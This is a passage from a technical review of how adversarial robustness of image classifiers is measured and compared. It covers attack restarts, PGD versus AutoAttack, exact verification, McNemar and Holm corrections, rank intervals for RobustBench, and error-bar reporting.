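- Croce and Hein averaged each attack's results over five runs and used whichever attack did better on average for each image.
- Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, used the same noise vectors throughout a series of attacks. Otherwise, they point out, even an unaltered image would eventually fail if tested often enough.
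- *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first fixing the randomness to a single value. If the attack fails even then, it is probably not working properly.
- *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends also testing a version of the defence without randomness.

Liu and colleagues took the third approach with two purification defences. Both lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew every random draw in advance.

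### Ranking attacks by three or four images

Some leaderboards rank attacks on one fixed network by how low they bring its accuracy. Croce and colleagues cite the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a network by Madry and colleagues, where the best attack led the second by 0.03 percentage points and the second led the third by 0.04. If the evaluation used all 10,000 test images, these leads amount to three and four images.

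If each attack varies as much between runs as AutoAttack did on the Gowal network, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.6, or 2.3 images. A lead of three images is then only 1.3 standard deviations, so new seeds could easily reverse the order. Choosing the best of ten runs would lower an attack's score by about 2.5 images on average, almost as much as the lead. The leading attacks may vary less if they use many restarts.

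A lucky run is still useful for measuring the network's robustness, because its lower score is a tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy. Luck is a problem only when researchers use the score to show that one attack is better than another.

Neither lead would be statistically significant evidence of a difference on images in general. Even if the weaker attack broke no image that the stronger one missed, the exact McNemar p-values would be 0.25 for a lead of three images and 0.125 for a lead of four.

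On the fixed test set, about five runs of each attack would detect a true three-image difference with 80% power. Croce and colleagues suggest comparing attacks on several networks instead, which also guards against attacks tuned to a single network. If each attack were run once on each of ten networks and one led by an average of three images, that lead would be about four times the standard error from the attacks' randomness.

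## How many restarts are needed before the number stops falling

Restarts reduce the overestimate of robust accuracy because each extra attempt breaks some images that had survived by luck. Averaging several runs of an attack does not reduce it. How long the score keeps falling depends on how hard the surviving images are to break.

### The decline as a formula

Let qᵢ again be the chance that a single attempt breaks image i. The image survives R independent attempts with probability (1 − qᵢ)ᴿ, so the expected robust accuracy after R attempts on n images is

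A(R) = (1/n) × Σ (1 − qᵢ)ᴿ.

Extra restarts lower the measured robust accuracy only through images with q between 0 and 1, where q is the probability that a single attempt breaks the image. Images with q = 0 survive every attempt, and images with q = 1 break at the first. By the rule of three, breaking an image with 95% probability takes about 3/q attempts, or more exactly 59 for q = 0.05 and 598 for q = 0.005.

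Suppose an attack on model A never breaks 6,000 of 10,000 test images and always breaks 3,650. A single restart breaks each of the other 350 with probability q, where q is 0.5 for 50 images, 0.05 for 100, and 0.005 for 200. On model B, the same attack never breaks 6,100 images and always breaks 3,850, and q is 0.5 for the other 50.

| Attempts per image | Model A | Standard deviation between runs, A | Model B | A's lead |
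|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.19% | 0.04 | 61.25% | +1.94 |
| 10 | 62.50% | 0.06 | 61.00% | +1.50 |
| 100 | 61.22% | 0.07 | 61.00% | +0.22 |
| 1,000 | 60.01% | 0.01 | 61.00% | −0.99 |

Model A's score falls by 3.2 points, while the variation between runs grows until at least the hundredth attempt. By then, each of the 200 hardest images has about a 60% chance of having survived, so chance affects the score more than it did at the first attempt, when nearly all of them survived. Averaging ten single-attempt runs would give 63.19% with a standard deviation of only 0.01 points, but that average would be 3.2 points too high.

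Model B overtakes model A only at the 139th attempt. An evaluator who stopped at ten attempts would put A ahead by 150 images, and if the models disagreed on 12% of images, McNemar's test would give z = 4.3. This result would correctly show that A does better against ten attempts on images of this kind, but B is the more robust model.

The curve flattens however many breakable images remain, so a flat curve doesn't show that the score is near its final value. Attempt R + 1 lowers the expected score by the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᴿ, and each term in that average shrinks or stays at zero as R grows. After ten attempts on model A, the eleventh breaks only four more images on average, although 250 breakable ones are left. Tenfold increases in the number of attempts are more informative. A's score falls by 0.7 points from 1 attempt to 10, by 1.3 points from 10 to 100, and by 1.2 points from 100 to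 1,000.

### What restarts did to published scores

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) attacked their CIFAR-10 network with up to 20 attempts per image, each of 40 PGD steps. Robust accuracy fell from 62.7% with two attempts to 62.5% with four, 62.4% with eight and 62.3% with 14, where it stayed through 20. Going from their usual five attempts to 20 lowered it by about 0.2 points, or 20 images. Repeating the same attack changed the score by only about 0.05 points, so the decline was more than noise.

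AutoAttack later measured 59.53% on this network, 2.8 points below the end of that curve, even though the curve looks nearly flat there. The number of attempts was not the main problem, since AutoAttack's targeted DLR stage alone reached almost the same figure, while its cross-entropy stage did not. PGD's score fell by 0.4 points between two and 20 attempts. If each further tenfold increase had lowered it by the same amount, PGD would have needed more than 100 million attempts per image to match AutoAttack.

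*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) includes a test with far more restarts. Its CIFAR-10 network scored 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100 steps, both without restarts. Marius Mosbach then tested the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%, but on only 1,000 of the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that restarts were not yet standard practice, though a 2018 paper by Mosbach and others had already found that restarts lower the accuracy of adversarially trained models.

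The drop from 57.2% to 52.9% combines the effect of the restarts with the effect of using fewer images. If the 1,000 images were a random subset, their selection adds a standard error of 1.5 points, so the restarts could have lowered the score by anything from 1.4 to 7.2 points. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) lists 54.92% for this network under AutoAttack and 54.76% under its own attack, so the 57.2% figure was at least 2.4 points too high. The score with 1,000 restarts was another 1.9 points lower, either because the subset was slightly harder than average or because the restarts found adversarial examples that the later attacks missed. Running the single-attempt attack on the same 1,000 images would have separated the two explanations.

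Restarts made a far larger difference to a k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the k strongest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the input can then make the output jump, which makes gradients a poor guide for an attack. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, the stage that uses no gradients, had lowered the score by more than 10 points after the gradient-based stages had finished. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

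The 30 attempts broke 60% of the images that had survived AutoAttack. If each attempt had the same chance of breaking any of these images, that chance would be about 3%, and 100 attempts would leave a robust accuracy below 1%. If the images that survived all 30 attempts were unbreakable, robust accuracy would stay at 7.40%. The result fits both assumptions. Because of this network, AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based stages.

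### Adversarial examples that PGD misses

For small networks, we can find out exactly how many adversarial examples an attack misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) did this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off, and once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear function. The program represents these states as 0-or-1 variables and searches for a combination that gives a wrong answer within the budget. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

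If every ReLU could switch, there would be too many combinations to check. The program therefore first calculates the range of inputs that each ReLU can receive within the budget, and most turn out to be always on or always off. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image could switch. The program needed 3.5 seconds per image on average and settled all 10,000 MNIST test images in about ten hours on eight processors.

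Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results in five cases. The budgets use a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The last column excludes images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

| Network and budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Images PGD missed | Share of breakable images that PGD broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 | 89% |
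| Fully connected, 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 71 | 88% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 | 82% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 | 79% |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 | 57% |

PGD overestimates robust accuracy by 0.27 to 9.76 points, depending on the network, so the error may not cancel out when networks are compared. The overestimate differs even between the two networks with a budget of 0.1, at 0.27 points for one and 0.71 for the other. The four convolutional networks share a design, but each was trained separately for its own budget, so the rows don't show what happens to a single network as the budget grows.

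On two CIFAR-10 networks, the program ran out of time on a few images, so the overestimate is known only within a range. It was 1.6 to 2.0 points for a small network with a budget of 2/255, and 0.8 to 1.1 points for a larger one with a budget of 8/255. These networks were far less robust than today's leading ones, and AutoAttack would probably have missed fewer examples than PGD did. The leading networks are still too large to verify exactly.

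Tjeng and colleagues also explain which images PGD misses. PGD climbs from each starting point to a particular end point, and the starting points that lead to an adversarial example form what they call its basin of attraction. With a random start, the per-image success probability q is the share of the permitted region that lies in such a basin. An image whose nearest adversarial example is only just within the budget probably has few others, and the basins are likely to be small.

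Tjeng and colleagues tested this by grouping breakable images by the distance to the nearest adversarial example and attacking each image once from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the budget. The images with the smallest q are therefore mostly those that would be truly robust under a slightly smaller budget. They point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the budget, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't.

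### More attempts or a different attack

As R grows, the expected score approaches the share of images with q = 0. Some of these images have adversarial examples that the attack can't reach from any starting point, so only a different attack can find them.

Croce and Hein's network with zero gradients scored 79.67% under PGD and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Where the gradient is zero, PGD stays at its starting point, so each restart only tests another random perturbation. Liu and colleagues attacked the same network using PGD with the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Four attempts of 25 steps each reduced accuracy to 40.26%, within four images of AutoAttack's result.

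The Carmon network shows a milder version of the same effect. Carmon and colleagues made 20 attempts, totaling 800 steps per image, and measured a robust accuracy of 62.3%. Liu and colleagues used PGD with only 100 steps and measured 60.64%, which is 1.7 points lower. They also used a different loss and a step size that shrinks during each attempt.

Better starting points help too. Ordinary PGD adds random noise to the image, which hardly changes the network's output. Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) instead gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the class scores, and starts the attack from there. The starting points then differ in the network's output as well as in the pixels. The table compares PGD and ODI, each given four attempts and 100 steps in total, against AutoAttack and Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack.

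| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2020, large, extra data | 66.75% | 66.06% | 65.88% | 65.78% |
| Carmon 2019 | 60.64% | 59.44% | 59.53% | 59.42% |
| Hendrycks 2019 | 56.43% | 55.32% | 54.92% | 54.76% |
| YOPO | 47.11% | 45.57% | 44.83% | 44.77% |
| MMA | 47.78% | 42.42% | 41.51% | 41.27% |
| Zhang–Xu 2020 | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% | 36.21% |

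YOPO and MMA are training methods. The MMA network leads the YOPO network by 0.67 points under PGD but trails it by 3.32 points under AutoAttack. The Zhang–Xu network is a more extreme example. Under PGD it is three images behind the Gowal network, which was among the best of its time, but under AutoAttack it is 29 points behind. An evaluator could not have detected this from the PGD scores alone, and the margin loss, which solved the problem of zero gradients on the other network, was not enough here.

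For well-behaved networks that have already faced AutoAttack, further attacks find far fewer new errors. MultiTargeted, which aims at a different wrong class in each restart, lowered the scores of the three leaders of 2021 by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. Adaptive Auto Attack then made the second-place network (Gowal in the table) misclassify nine more images. On one network, 180 restarts of a PGD variant came within 0.03 points of AutoAttack, which also suggests that different strong attacks sometimes reach nearly the same robust accuracy.

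A remaining overestimate of this size matters only for very close pairs. Adaptive Auto Attack lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.16 points across the CIFAR-10 networks that AutoAttack left above 42%, so two networks could swap places if they were within about 12 images of each other. One pair did, going from 59.66% and 59.64% under AutoAttack to 59.51% and 59.53% under Adaptive Auto Attack. The attack budget for the second network was slightly smaller, 0.031 instead of 8/255 (0.0314), so the comparison isn't quite fair. A lead of 34 images, such as the one near 71%, would probably survive a correction of this kind, but sampling error would still make the lead doubtful.

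### Where to spend the effort

An attack usually breaks an image quickly or not at all. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD with up to 1,000 steps on 12 robust networks from RobustBench. For the images that PGD broke, the median number of steps was two or three. Nearly all the computation therefore goes into images that survive. Two recent approaches try to reduce this waste.

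Doldo and colleagues stop PGD early by detecting cycles, which often occur when the step size is fixed. Suppose the loss rises towards a point just outside the budget. PGD steps over the edge, the projection brings it back, and the next gradient sends it to the other side of the same spot, from which it returns. Once a perturbation exactly matches an earlier one, every later step will repeat too, so the attempt can no longer succeed. Their program stores a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stops as soon as one recurs.

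The robust accuracies were identical with and without this check. It cut the number of steps by about 90 to 96% on eight of the 12 networks, by 42 and 46% on two more, and by less than 2% on the other two, both CIFAR-100 networks on which PGD rarely entered a cycle within 1,000 steps. The method requires a fixed step size and no momentum, so it can't be added directly to Auto-PGD.

The saved steps can be used for restarts. In another experiment, Doldo and colleagues allowed 500 steps per image and restarted from a new random point whenever a cycle appeared. On four of seven CIFAR networks, cycles began after about 40 steps on average, which leaves room for roughly a dozen attempts. Robust accuracy on these four was 0.25 to 0.34 points lower than with a single attempt. On the other three, where cycles came late or hardly at all, the change was between −0.10 and +0.03 points. Accuracy could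 rise slightly because the single attempt began at the unaltered image, while the attack with restarts used different starting points.

A dozen restarts thus lowered measured robust accuracy by about 0.3 points, close to what Carmon and colleagues found in 2019. The single-attempt scores with 1,000 steps were up to 3 points above the leaderboard's AutoAttack figures on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 points above them on CIFAR-100. Stopping at a cycle reduces PGD's computation, and restarting after one makes it slightly stronger, but neither lets it replace more varied attacks.

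To save computation, Adaptive Auto Attack ranks the remaining images by margin loss before each restart and drops those with the lowest values, on which the network is furthest from a mistake. It drops none at the start, then raises the dropped share by 10 percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, and more slowly after that, up to 97%. Attempts on the images it keeps lengthen from 25 to 50 steps.

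Liu and colleagues based this on a test with five networks. They called an image hard if 2,000 steps of ODI had failed to break it. Images that eventually broke tended to have higher losses than hard ones well before they broke, and the difference became clearer as the attack went on. The loss therefore gives some information about q that a record of failed attempts alone does not.

The attack also adapts its starting points. After the first attempt, it favours class weights with the same signs as the random weights that led to successful ODI attacks on this network. To check whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues reversed the signs. On the Zhang–Xu network, robust accuracy was 40.01% with the learned signs, 42.52% with random ones and 55.47% with reversed ones, all for the same number of steps. On the Carmon network, the figures were 59.63%, 59.80% and 59.81%, so starting points matter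 most on networks that are awkward to attack.

Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR networks tested, by about 0.1 points on average, with roughly a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the gradient computations. It counts the images it drops as robust, so its result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. But it is poorly suited to estimating what thousands of restarts would do, because the images it drops early probably include many with a small but non-zero q.

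### When to stop

No number of failed attempts proves that an image is robust, so an evaluator needs a rule for stopping. Even after 1,000 failures on an image, the chance q that a single attempt breaks it could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, in which case another 1,000 attempts would probably break it.

Each attempt is expected to break no more new images than the one before, so the next 50 attempts will on average break no more than the last 50 did. On model A, attempts 51 to 100 break about 42 images, and attempts 101 to 150 break about 27. This bound is useful for a small number of extra attempts but loose for a large number. For the 900 attempts from 101 to 1,000, it allows up to 750 more broken images, while the actual number in the example is 120.

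An evaluator comparing two models can stop adding attempts once the gap between their scores has settled, even if both scores are still falling. To check this, the evaluator can record both scores after 1, 10 and 100 attempts and see how much each tenfold increase changes the lead. In the example, A's lead shrinks by 0.44 points between 1 and 10 attempts and by 1.28 points between 10 and 100. A is still ahead after 100 attempts, but the larger second drop is a clear sign that the lead has not settled. For a lead of 34 images, stopping would be safe only once a tenfold increase changed the lead by just a few images.

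Computing time limits how many attempts are practical. Carmon and colleagues' attack with five attempts took 30 minutes on four GPUs for one network. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would take 100 hours, which helps explain why Mosbach used only a tenth of the test set. A faster way is to run the extra attempts only on a random sample and use the result to correct the full-set score, as with the quick and slow attacks discussed earlier.

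Tuning the steps before adding restarts is also usually worthwhile. With five attempts, going from 20 to 40 steps lowered the Carmon network's score by 0.4 points, from 62.9% to 62.5%, and required 100 extra steps per image. Going from five to 20 attempts of 40 steps lowered it by a further 0.2 points and required 600 extra steps per image.

### Equal effort for both models

Both models have to be tested under the same rule, whatever it is. Two identical copies of model A would appear to differ by 2 points if one were attacked once and the other 100 times. A developer makes this mistake by testing a new defence with a few restarts and comparing the result with a rival's score copied from a more thorough evaluation.

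Carmon and colleagues compared their network with Hendrycks and colleagues' network at similar attack effort. They used 57.4% for the Hendrycks network and mentioned the 52.9% from 1,000 restarts only in a note. This gave them a lead of 5.1 points instead of 9.6. AutoAttack later measured the lead at 4.6 points, so the comparison at similar effort was much more accurate, even though both of its scores were too high.

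However, an attack given the same number of attempts on two networks may not be equally strong against both. Carmon and colleagues had tuned their step size to do the most damage to their own network. Their five attempts of 40 steps left the Hendrycks network at 57.7%, while an older attack with a smaller step size and a single attempt of 20 steps left it at 57.4%. On their own network, the tuned attack was stronger, leaving it at 62.5%, compared with 63.1% under the older attack. The lead was therefore 4.8 points under the tuned attack and 5.7 under the older one. Carmon and colleagues took the lowest score that any attack achieved on each network. RobustBench does the same when an outside evaluation beats AutoAttack.

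Comparing networks by their lowest recorded scores is fair only if people have tried equally hard to attack each one. A network that researchers have attacked for years will have a tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy than a new one tested once with AutoAttack, and this may account for part of the new network's lead. When the lead is small, researchers should run the newest and strongest attack on both networks before deciding which is more robust.

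## Ranking many models and reporting the uncertainty

The CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench has 99 rows, so there are 4,851 pairs of networks to compare. If all 99 networks were equally robust, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 243 significant differences. A significant difference found by searching a long table may therefore not be real.

### Correcting for many comparisons

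Even five equally robust models make ten pairs, and if each pair is tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 29%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons m and tests every pair at that stricter level. Sture Holm's 1979 method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that pair and all later ones count as not significant. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5% and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's.

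The correction can determine whether a gap is significant. Chandrahas applied it to all 36 pairs among the nine language models mentioned earlier. The three non-significant gaps between neighbouring models were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. The published accuracies give each of these gaps an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would have been significant as single comparisons.

m should include every comparison made, even those left out of the paper. If a developer compares a new network with 20 rivals and reports the most favourable result, m is 20. No correction is needed if the developer decides in advance to compare the network with only one rival.

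### Five models 0.3 points apart

Suppose models A to E have true robust accuracies of 71.2%, 70.9%, 70.6%, 70.3% and 70.0%, every pair disagrees on 10% of images, and all five are tested on the same 10,000 images. The standard error of the difference between two models' measured accuracies is then 0.32 points, so the true accuracies of neighbouring models are slightly less than one standard error apart.

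Each pair of neighbouring models appears in the right order 83% of the time. The observed order of all five models is right only if all four neighbouring pairs are, which has a probability of 42% by numerical integration. Raising 83% to the fourth power would give 47%, which is too high because the pairs share models. If B's score is too low by chance, B is less likely to overtake A but more likely to fall behind C. Model A comes first 82% of the time. With 40,000 images, the whole order would be right about 89% of the time.

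Now suppose that the observed scores happen to equal the true ones. McNemar's test gives these results for the ten pairs:

| Gap | Pairs | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | A–E | 3.8 | 0.00015 |
| 0.9 points | A–D, B–E | 2.8 | 0.0044 |
| 0.6 points | A–C, B–D, C–E | 1.9 | 0.058 |
| 0.3 points | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 0.9 | 0.34 |

The three smallest p-values are below Holm's first three thresholds of 0.0050, 0.0056 and 0.0063. The fourth p-value, 0.058, is above its threshold of 0.0071, so the procedure stops with three significant pairs. The test set would need about 87,500 images for a gap of 0.3 points to reach the first threshold.

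Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, turn such pairwise results into an interval for each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

| Model | Significantly better than | Significantly worse than | Possible ranks |
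|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, E | none | 1 to 3 |
| B | E | none | 1 to 4 |
| C | none | none | 1 to 5 |
| D | none | A | 2 to 5 |
| E | none | A, B | 3 to 5 |

The five models don't divide into separate tied groups, because A is tied with C and C is tied with E, but A is significantly better than E. A leaderboard can show this with overlapping groups (A–B–C, B–C–D and C–D–E) or by printing the intervals. Unlike a list of ranks, the intervals also show which models might be the best, in this case A, B and C.

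Al Mohamad and colleagues use Tukey's honest significant difference test to set the significance threshold so that, among equally good items, the largest gap exceeds it only 5% of the time. For five models the threshold is 2.73 standard errors, slightly below Bonferroni's 2.81, and both give the same intervals here. Their method assumes independent errors, but it also works for models tested on the same images if every pair disagrees equally often, because the shared error cancels. Otherwise, McNemar's test with Bonferroni's threshold is a safe substitute. Al Mohamad and colleagues avoid the stepwise versions of Tukey's test because nobody has proved that these protect against declaring the wrong model better.

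An alternative is to simulate new scores many times, rank the models each time and record how far each rank moves, but this can fail when many entries are separated by small gaps, as on a leaderboard. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind that was meant to cover all the true ranks at once 90% of the time. When the items were close together, it did so in 47% of simulations with ten items, 3% with 30 and none with 50.

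They also define the rankability of a set of intervals as the share of pairs that the data distinguish. It is 0.3 in the example. When they ranked 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths within 30 days of surgery on the abdominal aorta, it was about 0.01, and nearly every hospital could have held nearly any rank.

### Why the top score tends to be too high

The top model in a table ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the test images happened to suit it. Luck has more influence on which model comes first when models are nearly equal, so the winning score tends to exceed the winner's true robust accuracy.

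If every pair of models disagrees on a share d of the n test images, the part of each score's sampling error that is not shared with the other models has a standard deviation of √(d/2n), which is 0.22 points for d = 10% and n = 10,000. The highest of several independent normal errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero for five models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The top score among equally robust models would therefore be too high by an average of 0.26, 0.34 or 0.56 points. Among ten equally robust models, the first would lead the second by about 12 images on average.

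The same thing happens within one laboratory when a developer trains ten versions of a network, attacks them all on the test set and submits the best. The leaderboard shows only that entry, so readers can't tell how many versions it beat. Using separate validation images to choose the version avoids the problem.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, took the ten best submissions on the public leaderboard of a Kaggle photo-quality contest and compared the first with each of the others on 8,400 hidden test items. After a Bonferroni correction, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

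CIFAR-10 has no hidden test set, so nobody can run this exact check on robust networks. However, Croce and colleagues attacked their networks on several related image sets and found that robust accuracy on those sets rose with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This makes it unlikely that the large differences on the leaderboard come from tuning to the test images, but it can't show whether differences of a few tenths of a point do.

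### What the leaderboard prints

For each network, RobustBench lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, all to two decimals. The best known figure is the lowest that any accepted attack has reached, and it determines the rank. Another column shows whether AutoAttack warned that Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The remaining columns give the use of extra training data, the architecture and the place of publication, and no column gives an uncertainty interval. Croce and colleagues report the variation between attack seeds only in an appendix to their paper. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 has the same columns. The older leaderboard for attacks on Madry's network also lists accuracies to two decimals without an interval.

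Under AutoAttack alone, the leading CIFAR-10 network is the one that Amini and colleagues made by adding a filter to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. It loses first place when networks are ranked by the leaderboard's best known figures, which now include results from a stronger attack. That attack uses both versions of APGD and replaces the filter's gradient with an approximation.

| Original network | Original, best known | With filter, AutoAttack | With filter, best known |
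|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson 2024, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng 2023, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang 2023, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the filtered network now scores below the original. AutoAttack had overestimated the first filtered network's robust accuracy by 218 images. The warning column missed this error because it flags only failures that Square Attack exposes.

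Most neighbouring entries are much closer than this. Among the first 50 rows of the CIFAR-10 table, 36 of the 49 gaps between neighbours are below half a point. If the two models in each pair disagree on 10% of images, a gap must be at least 0.62 points to be significant in a single comparison, and only eight of the 49 are that large. With a Bonferroni correction for all 4,851 pairs, the threshold rises to about 1.4 points. Only the gap between second and third place, at 1.51 points, exceeds it.

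The same threshold gives rank intervals for the whole table. The network in first place could be first or second. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* identifies its comparison networks by their RobustBench ranks, including No. 9 and No. 43. If we assume 10% disagreement, No. 9 could be anywhere from 7th to 11th, and No. 43 anywhere from 37th to 55th. No. 43's interval is wide because the 19 networks in that range are within 2.3 points of one another. Using measured disagreement would probably widen it further, because disagreement tends to be higher at lower scores.

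Three pairs in the first 50 rows have identical best known accuracies but different ranks. For example, two networks at 64.20% are ranked 16th and 17th. The leaderboard could simply rank both "16 to 17", which requires no statistical analysis.

### Trained networks and training methods

Each row of the leaderboard describes one trained network. A single evaluation of each network can support the claim that one is more robust than another. Most papers are meant to support a broader claim, that their training method produces more robust networks, which also requires accounting for the variation between repeated trainings.

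Robust accuracy often varies little between training runs. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 points over three trainings of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Over five trainings of the same architecture, *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports standard deviations of 0.18 points for standard adversarial training and 0.13 for its own method. The new method's average is 2.3 points higher, more than 20 standard errors, so variation between training runs can't explain the gain.

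Other methods vary more between trainings. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three trainings. Two versions of its fast method average 63.0% and 62.1%. The standard error of that difference is about 0.5 points, so three trainings of each are too few to tell which is better.

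Small gains need this check most. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% ± 0.20 under AutoAttack over four trainings, with gains of 0.46 and 0.35 points over two earlier methods. It takes the figures for those methods from previous work rather than rerunning them. If each of those figures came from a single training with the same spread, the standard error of the difference would be 0.22 points, and the gains would be 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors. With a spread estimated from only four trainings, a gain has to reach about 3.2 standard errors to be significant. If the earlier figures are averages over several trainings, the evidence is somewhat stronger.

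This example also shows how a standard deviation can mislead. Without the paper's safeguard, about half of all training runs end in catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy collapses to nearly zero. Averaging only the successful runs would give a high robust accuracy with a small standard deviation.

With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, detecting a 0.3-point gain with 80% power requires training each method about eight times. This is usually too expensive for large networks, which is one reason the top models on the leaderboard were each trained only once.

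Some of the variation between trainings is sampling error. If two trainings produce networks that are equally robust on images in general but disagree on a share d of the n test images, their scores will still differ, each with a standard deviation of √(d/2n). Disagreement on 6.6% of 10,000 images would produce the 0.18 points mentioned above. The best of several trainings may therefore do no better than the others on new images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a 2023 paper in which Jordan found, for ordinary accuracy, almost no correlation between a training seed's success on one test set and its success on another.

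Certified robustness can behave quite differently. In the same study of model seeds, ten MNIST networks with nearly identical clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 28.9 points in the share of 100 images that a verification program could prove robust. The networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.97, so the differences between them were real. But on pictures of the Martian surface, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

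The study compares its spreads with the largest gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.0 to 9.9 points. None of the 11 reports a confidence interval. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about the gains but doesn't refute them, because the study's ten networks had ordinary training, and results from methods designed to make networks provably robust may vary much less.

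The ranking of two defences can even depend on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences meant to keep language models from learning harmful behaviour. In its main tables, one defence has the lower (better) harmful score in two settings, with 15.7 against 27.5 in the first. Two more seeds reversed the order in both settings. In the first, the defence that had scored 15.7 scored 44.4 and 36.9, while the other stayed near 25.

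### Error bars and the NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks authors to fill in a checklist. Question 7 is whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under its guidelines, authors who answer "Yes" should state what the bars measure, such as variation across training seeds or data splits, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

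Two robustness papers from 2025 show how authors can handle the question, though they are too few to show what is typical. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, answer "No" and give no justification. They compare 36 image classifiers and find that attacks succeed 27.9% of the time on average against models trained by contrastive learning and 28.4% against self-supervised ones. Success rates within the self-supervised group run from about 10% to more than 60%, so the half-point difference between the averages is not meaningful. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the type of training matters little, and error bars would have shown readers how small the difference is compared with the spread within a group.

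*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also answers "No". It reports only the mean of ten runs per experiment, although the spread could have been calculated from the same runs.

Papers that do print a ± mean different things by it:

- In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, it is the standard deviation over training seeds. The standard error of the four-training average would be half as large, 0.10 points.
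- In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, it is the standard deviation over attack seeds, with the classifiers unchanged.
- In *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting attacked images, it is the standard deviation over three seeds. Under PGD, it ranges from 2.2 to 5.6 points for the detector's various scores.
- In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, the table's caption calls the numbers variances, while the text calls them standard deviations.

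None of these figures includes the error from the choice of test images. A score of 50.45% on 10,000 images has a sampling error of 0.50 points, two and a half times the printed ± of 0.20. A reader who treats the ± as the total uncertainty will be far too confident about the model's robust accuracy on images outside the test set.

Even correct error bars can leave it unclear which method is better. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 62.12% ± 0.42 for its own method, in bold, and 61.58% ± 0.12 for a simpler method, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. If the ± values are standard deviations over the three seeds, the difference is about two standard errors, which is not significant with so few training runs. Bold type in a results table marks the highest number, but readers easily mistake it for evidence of a real difference.

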